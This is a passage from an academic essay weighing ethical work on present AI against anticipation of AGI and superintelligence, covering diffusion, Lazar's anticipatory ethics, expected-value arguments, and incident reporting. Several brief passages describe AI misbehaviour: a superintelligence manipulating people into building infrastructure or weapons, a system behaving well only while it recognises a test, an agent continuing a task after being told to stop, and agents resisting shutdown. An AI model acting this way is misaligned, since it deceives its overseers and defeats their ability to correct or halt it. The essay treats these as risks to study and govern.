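Many of the conditions for a future disaster already exist, such as unaccountable companies, regulators without the power to inspect them, and power concentrated in very few hands. Loi and colleagues describe how these could lead to catastrophe without a rogue machine. In their account, human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but acknowledge that this suspicion needs empirical research.

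On this view, work on present systems is also the best preparation for more capable ones. An authority that can force an employer to hand over a hiring system's records has lawyers, inspectors and some practice in using them, all of which it would need to deal with a more dangerous system. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend working on the manipulation that AI already makes possible, often by human scammers, through training and software like those we use against phishing. They say that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics may be interesting but yields no concrete steps.

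A bolder version of the argument holds that such work would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from remarks in the press and call it the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean any ordinary human limitation, including ignorance, bias and recklessness, in those who design, use or regulate AI. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
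2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. We have good reason to reduce them anyway, whatever we think about existential risk.
4. If we can reduce the risk by doing what we should do anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. So there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues first object to the fourth step. Having one good way to reduce a risk does not show that we should neglect the others, unless pursuing both would take too many resources, and defenders of the argument would have to show that it does. They also doubt the first step, because several research groups could each work carefully and independently yet produce results that are dangerous only in combination. If defenders answer that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty, they must count every harm from any technology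 as a result of human frailty, and their advice then amounts to telling people to make fewer mistakes.

To say something more useful, the defender has to specify which mistakes she means. Whether it is reckless to let an agent run unsupervised for six months, for example, depends on what such agents tend to do, so she has to study the scenarios she hoped to leave aside. Swoboda and colleagues add that we may get only one chance with a superintelligence, and that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough in time. Leading experts disagree so much about the danger that at least one group of them must be badly wrong.

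These replies defeat the claim that correcting human failings would be enough, but they leave largely intact the more modest claim that present work is good preparation. Its weak point is that preparation has to suit future systems. Inspectors who know how to compare a system's treatment of men and women have a valuable skill, but it may not help them find out whether an agent is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

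### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the present-first view its most influential economic argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. Developers turn new methods into products, people adopt the products, and users reorganise their work, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, however fast the methods improve.

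Their evidence comes partly from high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Failures can make institutions cautious. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Consumer adoption also looks slower when measured by hours of use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people are still adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable".

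If this is right, ethicists will have years to watch the effects arrive, and somebody will be making a decision at every step. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2025 that there was no need to envision a world beyond the one they described. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial society but futile to try to predict computers. But the world they describe includes AI far more advanced than today's, so the limit they recommend on anticipation is fairly distant.

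The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals may avoid complicated prediction tools, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another study found that use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a single year. Both sides can be right about the numbers, since many people may use a tool for only a few minutes a week. Such brief use may well affect a patient's treatment even though it hardly changes a hospital's productivity. The reply is stronger for AI companies themselves, which can use their newest models for research without any outside institution slowing them down. If that research produces much better models, the slow pace of hospitals will be a poor guide to what happens next.

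Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised or clarified their position. In September 2025, they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they would turn from AI's present effects to its medium-term ones. In May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they stressed that slow diffusion supports their predictions about jobs but not their views on misuse. Somebody who wants to attack a power grid does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they want schools, hospitals and small government agencies to build it now.

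They also now give more weight to recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. Their original essay called the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that will regularly test how close AI is to this point. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try only to shield them from AI. The best-known defenders of slow diffusion now spend much of their time preparing for advanced AI, so a lecturer who wants to leave it out can't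 easily rely on them for support.

### If progress is fast

The argument from slow diffusion is about how quickly AI spreads outside the laboratory, so it holds even if models improve rapidly, as long as people and organisations still decide how to use them. It fails if self-improving systems remove the bottlenecks those decisions create, and it does not apply to attackers.

The argument from known victims does not depend on how fast AI progresses. Amazon's rejected applicants have the same claim on ethicists' attention whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or never. Fast progress would only increase the number of other people with such a claim.

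Most of the argument from corporate interest also holds however fast AI advances, and it becomes more urgent if a few companies gain power quickly. The exception is the accusation of hype. If a company builds the AGI it promised, the promise was not hype, although it may still have helped the company avoid regulation.

Causes shared by present and future harms are harder to classify as one problem or the other. Weak accountability would be dangerous whether progress is fast or slow, but repairing it takes time. An agency needs a law, a budget and trained inspectors, and rebuilding a damaged democracy takes far longer than setting up an agency. With thirty years, a government could strengthen its institutions generally and trust them to handle later systems. If it has only three, it must decide which powers to create first, and it cannot do that well without some idea of what those systems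 will be able to do.

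## The case for anticipating highly capable systems

A government with three years to prepare for more capable AI needs somebody to think about such systems before they exist. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends this kind of work in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. His main reason is that a technology can do serious harm before anyone has developed a remedy, in which case its designers have to reduce the danger beforehand. He thinks anticipatory work is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

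1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a research discovery and its use throughout society.
3. The possible outcomes vary widely, from very bad to very good.
4. People have levers with which to influence the outcome in advance.

### The four conditions in 2026

Lazar's case for the first condition rests largely on "reasoning" models, which were new when he wrote. Earlier language models spent the same amount of computation on every fragment of text, whether it was the word "the" or a crucial step in a proof, and they tended to build on a mistake instead of going back to correct it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so they can work longer on hard problems and abandon an approach that fails. Lazar went further in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a set of slides from 2026, where he writes that anyone who had seen today's coding agents in 2022 would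 have called them AGI. The first condition clearly holds, although Lazar still counts memory and creativity as weaknesses and leaves open whether progress will slow down where nobody can easily check a model's answers.

The second is more disputed, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. Lazar replies that the companies that conduct or fund the most advanced AI research also own or control computer systems that all of society relies on, so they can deliver a new model as an ordinary update. Google's search method took about five years to go from a doctoral project to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new way of predicting which links people click could go from a research conference to Facebook's 700 million users within months. These examples show how fast companies can deliver a product, but Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with how long users take to reorganise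 their work around it.

But remedies such as regulation are slow too, so AI does not have to spread very quickly to arrive before them. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI depend on technical standards. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these standards did not appear on schedule. An amendment has since postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

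Nobody can observe the third condition directly. In slides from 2026, Lazar says that by the end of the 2030s networked computers might be unusable and AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world, or AI might turn out to be the best hope for failing institutions. Some of this range reflects our ignorance. Ethicists can help steer the outcome if it is still open, but they can only help people prepare if it is already settled but unknown.

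Lazar thinks ethicists have more ways to steer AI than they had with nanotechnology or cloning, where they could do little except advise on whether scientists should proceed. Companies design an agent's behaviour when they build it, and ethicists can influence that design or propose useful products that nobody has thought of. By 2026 Lazar was reporting that models analyse moral problems at least as well as human experts, but that agents still break norms they understand, so designing their behaviour does not yet work reliably. Most ethicists also have no access to this design work, because a few companies control it. Lecturers can influence it indirectly, through students who go on to work at those companies.

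### Did early warnings reduce discrimination?

Lazar's main example of success is research on algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and he holds that the harm so far has been less severe than their papers might have led readers to fear. He credits the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed ways to reduce them and argued against using systems that nobody could repair.

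We would also expect modest harm if the warnings had been exaggerated. And the harm would look modest if most of it went unnoticed, since rejected applicants seldom learn that a program marked them down. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to know what would have happened without the warnings, which Lazar does not estimate.

One of his cases allows a rough comparison. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces by gender. Accuracy differed widely between groups and was lowest for darker-skinned women. By August 2018, when researchers repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested programs from two companies that the first test had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4 percent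 of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 percent, far more than the new versions from the three companies Buolamwini and Gebru had named.

This is decent evidence that the audit changed products. It would be stronger if somebody had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because we don't know how much they had improved without being audited. We also can't tell from a lower error rate on test photographs how many people avoided harm.

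More importantly, these programs were already on sale. Gebru, who opposes the pursuit of AGI, could cite her own audit as a success for the study of present systems. Lazar's claim that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early" allows for this. The example supports finding problems early in a product's life, but it offers little support for ethical work on systems nobody has built. The Human Genome Project's ethics budget is a closer parallel.

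### Hype and determinism

Critics charge that anticipatory ethics repeats the industry's marketing. Lazar answers that conditional claims cannot plausibly add to hype, because describing what would follow if agents became reliable is different from saying that they will. He adds that calling something hype does not refute the progress companies have demonstrated, and that an accurate description of a remarkable technology may sound exaggerated. He is right about the progress, but he underestimates how easily listeners forget that a claim is conditional. A warning that agents could replace an entire profession repeats what their makers would like investors to believe. Ethicists can limit the damage by stating their evidence for the condition, and Lazar encourages this by considering only plausible extensions of today's systems.

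Lazar takes the charge of technological determinism more seriously. He means the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. People predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in filter bubbles and that synthetic text would destroy democracy, but the effects turned out to be more complicated. Lazar finds the same mistake in much of the theory of extinction from AI, which holds that superintelligence would kill us whatever kind of world it enters.

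To avoid the mistake, he looks for features that make an outcome more likely without making it certain. For instance, a few platform companies dominate today's digital economy, and agents that work unsupervised would extend the reach of whoever controls them, so we should expect agents to concentrate power further. This outcome depends on the economy as much as on the agents, so people could change it, perhaps by building agents that answer to their users instead of the platforms.

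His criticism of the extinction theorists is less fair. Some causes, such as a large asteroid, are so powerful that their surroundings hardly matter. Whether a superintelligence would be such a cause depends on what superintelligence is like, and calling their view deterministic does not settle that.

Another kind of determinist believes that AGI will come whatever anyone does. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that this belief can help bring AGI about, because competitors race to be first when they are sure somebody will build it. If so, the arrival of AGI depends partly on people's choices, and ethicists can ask whether anyone should build it.

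### Reasons that do not depend on extinction

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that the public should decide whether to build AGI. A few people at a few companies are making that decision now, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". Companies that ask for the public's views still choose the questions, and tens of billions of dollars of investment limit which answers they can act on. But the public didn't vote on electricity or the internet. Lazar and Pascal therefore need to anticipate AGI's effects well enough to show that it would change society too profoundly to be left to ordinary commercial freedom.

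Proponents of addressing these systems now would still worry if the public approved of AGI and it did what people asked. A system better than most people at every mental task would also be better at governing. Schools and government agencies would have good reason to let it enforce their rules, then write them, and eventually decide what the rules are for. Each step may look sensible, but people would end up no longer governing themselves, even though no machine had seized power. A defender of such arrangements could reply that voters already delegate decisions to central banks and can take them back. But voters cannot take back a task that nobody remembers how to do, and research on automation suggests that people who only supervise a machine do badly when they have to step in.

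Some future systems might also have interests of their own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company confines her, watches her, secretly tests her in simulated situations and modifies her goals. Such techniques are standard in AI safety and wrong nobody if the system is only a tool, but they may seriously wrong Emma if she can suffer. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until the conflict between safety and ethical treatment is resolved.

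They chose an emulation partly because useful ones are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to deny that Emma matters. Once a company sells millions of copies of her, admitting that she matters will be expensive. Companies could start with smaller steps. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Long and colleagues, recommends that they acknowledge the question, test advanced systems for signs of consciousness or agency, and prepare policies to match the results, according to the summary in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025). Gebru and her colleagues object to talk of "digital minds", and their objection applies here because a company might like to blame a mind for what its product did. But a being can deserve protection without being responsible for anything, as infants do.

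Lazar adds that our moral and political theories assume people of roughly equal abilities who depend on one another, whereas software agents could copy, merge or divide themselves. One person, one vote, for example, makes little sense if a voter can produce a million copies of itself overnight.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence is worth creating. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already endangers itself. Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this liability. The comparison is uneven because it sets a whole lineage of crabs against a single species and ignores the many unintelligent lineages that died out. Klotz's ethical conclusion is that people who create a new kind of intelligent being are responsible for giving it conditions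 in which it can flourish. The flawed comparison does not undermine this conclusion, which requires only that the value of general intelligence be uncertain.

Not all of these questions can be left to a superintelligence, even though it would presumably reason better than we do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this option and notes that some problems arise too early or leave only a brief chance to act. The clearest example is the decision to build a superintelligence, which must be made before there is one to consult.

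### Large stakes and tiny probabilities

The best-known argument for attending to future AI multiplies the size of a catastrophe by its probability. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average.

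Suppose a funder can either save 1,000 lives for certain or pay for research that might make extinction slightly less likely. The research does as much good as the alternative if it lowers the probability by the amount in the last column:

| What extinction would cost | Lives | Reduction worth 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| Bostrom's future on earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 trillion |
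| Bostrom's future of digital minds (10⁵² lives), at a 1 percent chance | 10⁵⁰ | 1 in 10⁴⁷ |

A large research programme might lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9 percent, which is 8,000 times the reduction in the first row. People could debate that estimate using evidence of what the researchers found and who used it. But nobody could have evidence that a grant lowers the risk by 1 in 10 trillion instead of raising it by as much, perhaps by encouraging countries to race. In the lower rows, the funder cannot learn from the calculation whether the research does good or harm, because multiplying by an enormous number of lives only magnifies her guess.

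An arithmetic error in Bostrom's paper illustrates the problem. He assumes a 1 percent chance of a future with 10⁵² lives and estimates the value of reducing the risk of losing it by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He puts that value at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but the correct figure is 10³⁰. An error by a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion, so better evidence about the numbers would hardly affect it either.

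The larger figures also depend on existential risk falling almost to zero. Bostrom reports that people who have studied this risk typically put it at 10 to 20 percent for this century. If it stayed at 20 percent in every century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average, and almost none of the 10¹⁶ people would ever live, even if we survived AI.

His better argument for taking small estimates seriously is that they may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the analysis were flawed. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger because of one reassuring calculation, but the same doubt applies to calculations of how much good a grant will do.

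Ignoring tiny probabilities also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate this with a dying person who receives a ticket for more life. In a simple version, the first ticket is good for one year, and she can keep swapping her ticket for one that is worth ten times as many years but is only 99.9% as likely to work. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 10,000 of them she has about 1 chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die today.

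Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking risky options has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories imply that any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something enormous enough. Timid theories imply that it is sometimes better to pass up an arbitrarily large gain than to take a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories allow one option to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

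The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory is a tool we can do without when it fails. It fails for the funder when nobody can say whether her money would raise or lower the risk.

People can also cite enormous stakes to argue for developing AI faster. Belsunces Gonçalves records that the investor Marc Andreessen described deaths that AI could have prevented if nobody had slowed it down as "a form of murder". Lazar's argument relies only on a "non-trivial prospect" of transformative AI within a decade, not on stakes of this kind.

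### Two agendas from 2026

In his 2026 slides, Lazar asks, "What if AGI doesn't kill us all?" He takes extinction seriously but thinks that preventing it through governance is mostly a matter of political will, and so not very interesting to a philosopher. This fits Müller's view that a problem belongs to ethics only if we do not readily know what is right. Lazar wants to work out which moral reasons should guide an AI agent, how to regulate AI without concentrating power in the name of safety, and which institutions will fail first when agents start using systems designed for people.

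Little of this work exists yet. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), Duvenaud, who helped convene the workshop, says there is "still basically no plan or positive vision". He would like experts to speculate more and suspects they avoid it because it looks amateurish.

In a report published by Fudan University in Shanghai in June 2026, Yang and colleagues argue that regulators treat risk as an outside event whose probability they can estimate, whereas talking to an AI every day changes people, so harm can grow within the relationship. They call this "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's description of human life as taking place in shared spheres. Their main example is an American who formed an attachment to Google's Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father has sued Google. But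 Gemini was already in use, so this example supports studying present systems at least as much as future ones.

Yang and colleagues propose an "intelligent contract" for superintelligence. If an AI found that two of its norms conflicted, such as a duty to break down a door to save someone and a ban on damaging property, it would suspend the decision and refer it to a committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with public participation. The committee's ruling would become a new rule for the system. In votes on revising the contract, a superintelligence would count for as much as a person who had refused all technological enhancement. They reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a far stronger superintelligence would have no reason to obey.

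It is also unclear why a superintelligence would keep an equal contract if the other parties were too weak to enforce it. Yang and colleagues draw on Thomas Hobbes, but he thought people needed a sovereign partly because they were roughly equal in strength and had reason to fear one another. Equal votes would also mean little if the superintelligence could copy itself.

Proponents of acting early retell an ancient Chinese story about the physician Bian Que, who warned a duke of an illness that was still only in his skin. The duke felt well and said that doctors like to treat the healthy so they can take the credit. By the time the disease had reached his marrow, Bian Que could do nothing and fled. The duke was wrong, but his suspicion was not foolish. Critics of the AI industry have a similar suspicion about executives who warn of superintelligence.

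Lazar wants to preserve liberal democracy. Yang and colleagues say their ultimate purpose is to build a country strong in science and technology, but they also fear that multinational technology companies will rule through superintelligence, and they want people to make the final decisions.

Yang and colleagues disagree with Lazar about whether superintelligence will resemble today's AI. Lazar thinks ethicists can usefully study transformative AI now only if it will grow out of systems like today's and arrive in a world much like today's, and in 2025 he expected both. Yang and colleagues expect a break from today's systems, after which AI will no longer be a tool. If they are right, ethicists cannot usefully study it now by Lazar's test. His assumption that the world will stay much the same also looks weaker. In 2025 he called the world's social structures "comparatively stable", but by 2026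 his MINT Lab was describing the institutions that have preserved freedom and equality as "in freefall".

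## The case for work that serves both concerns

If superintelligence develops from systems like today's, as Lazar expects, some work on today's systems should also help people prepare for it. Several writers conclude that ethicists often don't have to choose between addressing current systems and future ones. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, makes this argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

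### What both camps could support

Baum calls the camps presentists and futurists, and thinks they approach AI from opposite directions. Presentists start with current AI and ask what it does to society, while futurists who worry about society start with effects that would change humanity's whole future and ask which technologies could cause them. Baum finds it ironic that valuing all people equally leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it because far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

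He would rather divide the field into people who develop AI for its own sake and people who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could jointly support a norm among AI researchers of caring about the effects of their work, technical research that makes any AI safer, and policy that stays useful as AI changes. This division works less well now, because the companies trying to build AGI say that it will benefit everybody, which by their own account puts them in the same group as Gebru.

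The norm matters to futurists because it may last. A researcher who habitually asks whom her systems could harm will presumably keep asking as they become far more capable. Baum advises starting with present issues such as discrimination, which researchers and governments already take seriously. He also expects some of the people this attracts to come to care about the distant future. Presentists could reasonably wonder whether he is proposing cooperation or trying to recruit people from their side.

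Baum (2016) had already illustrated the technical research in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A drone that hunts terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence that trades stocks should not physically attack people. Both harms are side effects of pursuing another goal, so a general method for avoiding side effects would help with both. But a method that works on drones may fail on a superintelligence, which might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Futurists therefore need research that presentists do not, into which methods will still work on a superintelligence.

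Baum expects lawyers and officials who deal with today's AI to learn things they will need for future systems. He also recommends writing rules that are general enough to outlast a particular technology, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". That rule would not go out of date, but it is so vague that a court could hardly tell whether someone had broken it.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues more modestly that each camp has good reason to take the other's work seriously. Policies and collaborations that begin now could affect long-term outcomes, so people who fear superintelligence should care about them. People who work on privacy or bias could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. For instance, someone who audits hiring programs would want to know whether employers will soon let agents conduct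 whole interviews, because an audit that only checks how a program ranks applications would miss most of what such an agent does.

### Four dimensions in place of one line

Häggström dislikes the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because the supposedly distant systems may arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the labels combine four separate choices:

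- **Capabilities:** whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones. Amazon's screening program is at one end, and an agent that runs a recruitment department for months is towards the other.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future. An applicant loses a job this year, but widespread use of such programs might entrench inequality for generations.
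- **Certainty:** whether to study problems we understand fairly well or more speculative ones. Researchers have measured the error rates of face classifiers, but nobody has measured what a superintelligence would want.
- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the largest. An invented line in a patient's file is a small harm by comparison with extinction.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a subject can be high on one and low on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly study the medium- and long-term effects of current or somewhat better systems, because few others do. One of their questions is how data-intensive applications are changing what people expect to keep private. Researchers who take "long-term" to mean superintelligence can easily overlook this question.

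Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the certainty and the extremity of AI's impacts as motives for choosing a research subject. These motives often conflict because the largest harms tend to be ones that nobody has observed, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict explains much of the division between the camps. Moral views also affect the choice. Someone who believes that we should help the worst-off first will probably study AI and social justice however she weighs certainty against extremity.

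Separating the dimensions can also show what a dispute is about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at that point. A lecturer whose colleague objects to teaching a week on superintelligence could ask whether the colleague objects to advanced systems or to speculation. If the objection is only to speculation, the colleague may accept a week on who is responsible for what unsupervised agents do.

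### Agreement without shared reasons

Some disagreements will remain even after everyone has stated them clearly. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the camps borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

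They suggest four subjects for such work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and technology that secretly shapes what people think and do. On the last subject, a presentist may worry about companies that exploit personal data to influence their customers, while a futurist may worry that a government could one day use similar tools to make its values permanent. Both have reason to support a law requiring transparency from anyone who uses such tools.

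Stix and Maas support their case with historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and persuaded officials, which helped make the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty possible. The nanotechnology community, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, and Stix and Maas argue that it missed an opportunity to promote responsible development. These examples suggest that unity helps, but a few chosen cases can't show that it caused the success. The missile scientists may have agreed, and persuaded officials, because the evidence was good.

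Such agreement can extend to very different groups. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) supports keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. A union might take human control to mean that no program may dismiss a worker, while a group that fears extinction might take it to mean that nobody may build a superintelligence.

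Stix and Maas warn about this danger themselves. If the parties agree only on a vague principle, they get no policy and stop discussing their differences. An agreement may also collapse when AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Signing one too early may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

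### A worked example: incident reporting

A law that requires organisations to report when AI causes harm, or nearly does, is specific enough to count as work that serves both concerns. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Suppose each report names the system, what it was supposed to do, what it did, whom it affected and how somebody noticed. A hospital reports that a transcription tool put an invented sentence in a patient's file. A software company reports that an agent kept working on a task after an engineer told it to stop, and that the engineer shut it down before it did any damage.

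The first report gives an ethicist an identifiable victim and the names of the companies responsible. With enough similar reports, she can find out whether the tool invents more text for patients with certain accents. The second report has no victim, but a safety researcher can use it to check whether agents ignore instructions more often as they become more capable. The first report can also help the safety researcher judge how well people supervise machines, if the invented sentence went unnoticed for months. The ethicist can learn from the second which company let an agent run with so little control.

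The ethicist and the safety researcher might well disagree when they draft the reporting law. The ethicist may want patients to be able to file reports, and courts and journalists to be able to read them. The safety researcher may prefer confidential reports, because engineers admit near misses more readily if nobody can sue them. The law could satisfy both by making reports of actual harm public and keeping near misses confidential. The ethicist would still need audits to detect discrimination, which may never look like an incident because each rejected application seems ordinary and only statistics on thousands of them reveal the pattern.

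Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the two fields have used this common ground unevenly. Among the papers they classify as constructively bridging the divide, 13 of 38 from safety discussed the information and legal powers that public oversight needs, but only 1 of 21 from ethics did. Ethicists discussed these needs more often in papers attacking the safety field, in 7 of 26.

Tools for understanding a model's decisions also serve both concerns. A rejected applicant needs an explanation she can act on, such as which qualification she lacked, while a safety researcher wants to monitor and control what goes on inside the model. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the safety field's methods for inspecting a model's internal workings could make ethicists' audits more thorough. That seems right for finding the cause of a bias, though an applicant may not be able to act on a diagram of those workings.

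### How separate the camps are

In their December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller measured the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either field, leaving 6,442.

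They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed, while a paper whose matches all come from one list counts as purely safety or purely ethics. Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written together. The figure of 83.1 percent for collaborations within one camp comes from this network. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half.

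The keywords may exaggerate the separation. One match is enough to classify a paper as pure, and the safety list includes general terms such as "explainability", "testing" and "validation". A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could therefore count as pure safety. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers, the false positive rates were 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers' labels still depended on the keywords.

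Scoring authors by their papers also tends to give co-authors similar scores, even if nobody chose collaborators by camp, because two people who write a safety paper together both get safety matches from it. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this effect, so the comparison cannot correct for it.

They describe these collaborations as mostly between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which cannot be right. An author whose papers match only safety keywords can never have written with one whose papers match only ethics keywords, because their joint paper would have to match only the safety keywords and also only the ethics keywords. Yet the separate figures they give for safety and ethics researchers (73.5 and 68.2 percent) are consistent with 83.1 percent overall only if about one link in six joins the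 two groups. The groups must therefore include some of the mixed authors.

Roytburg and Miller claim in their abstract that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. They kept this claim in the version published in July 2026, but the figures behind it are for authors, not papers. For pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between the two. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of these chains. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and the division between safety and ethics adds little to it.

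Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of the pairs with one researcher from each camp and 15 percent of the pairs of ethicists, so by this measure ethicists were no closer to one another than to safety researchers. The fields largely write separately, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field. But many researchers have worked on subjects from both, which is encouraging for anyone who wants the two fields to cooperate.

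### When the aims compete

Roytburg and Miller recommend tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when improving the safeguards makes the model less fair, or the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a case in which methods for reducing toxic language biased models against marginalised groups. They also find a dispute about open models, which anybody can download. Some researchers value these models as protection against dependence on a few companies, and others fear that they make misuse easier. Setting aside their reasons does not help the two sides agree, because those reasons lead them to support opposite laws.

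Even when two aims are compatible, they compete for money. Suppose a funder scores what a single grant could achieve, and half a grant does half as much good:

| Use of the grant | Good for people harmed now | Good against future catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing hiring programs | 10 | 1 |
| Studying agents that resist shutdown | 1 | 10 |
| Half to each | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 6 |

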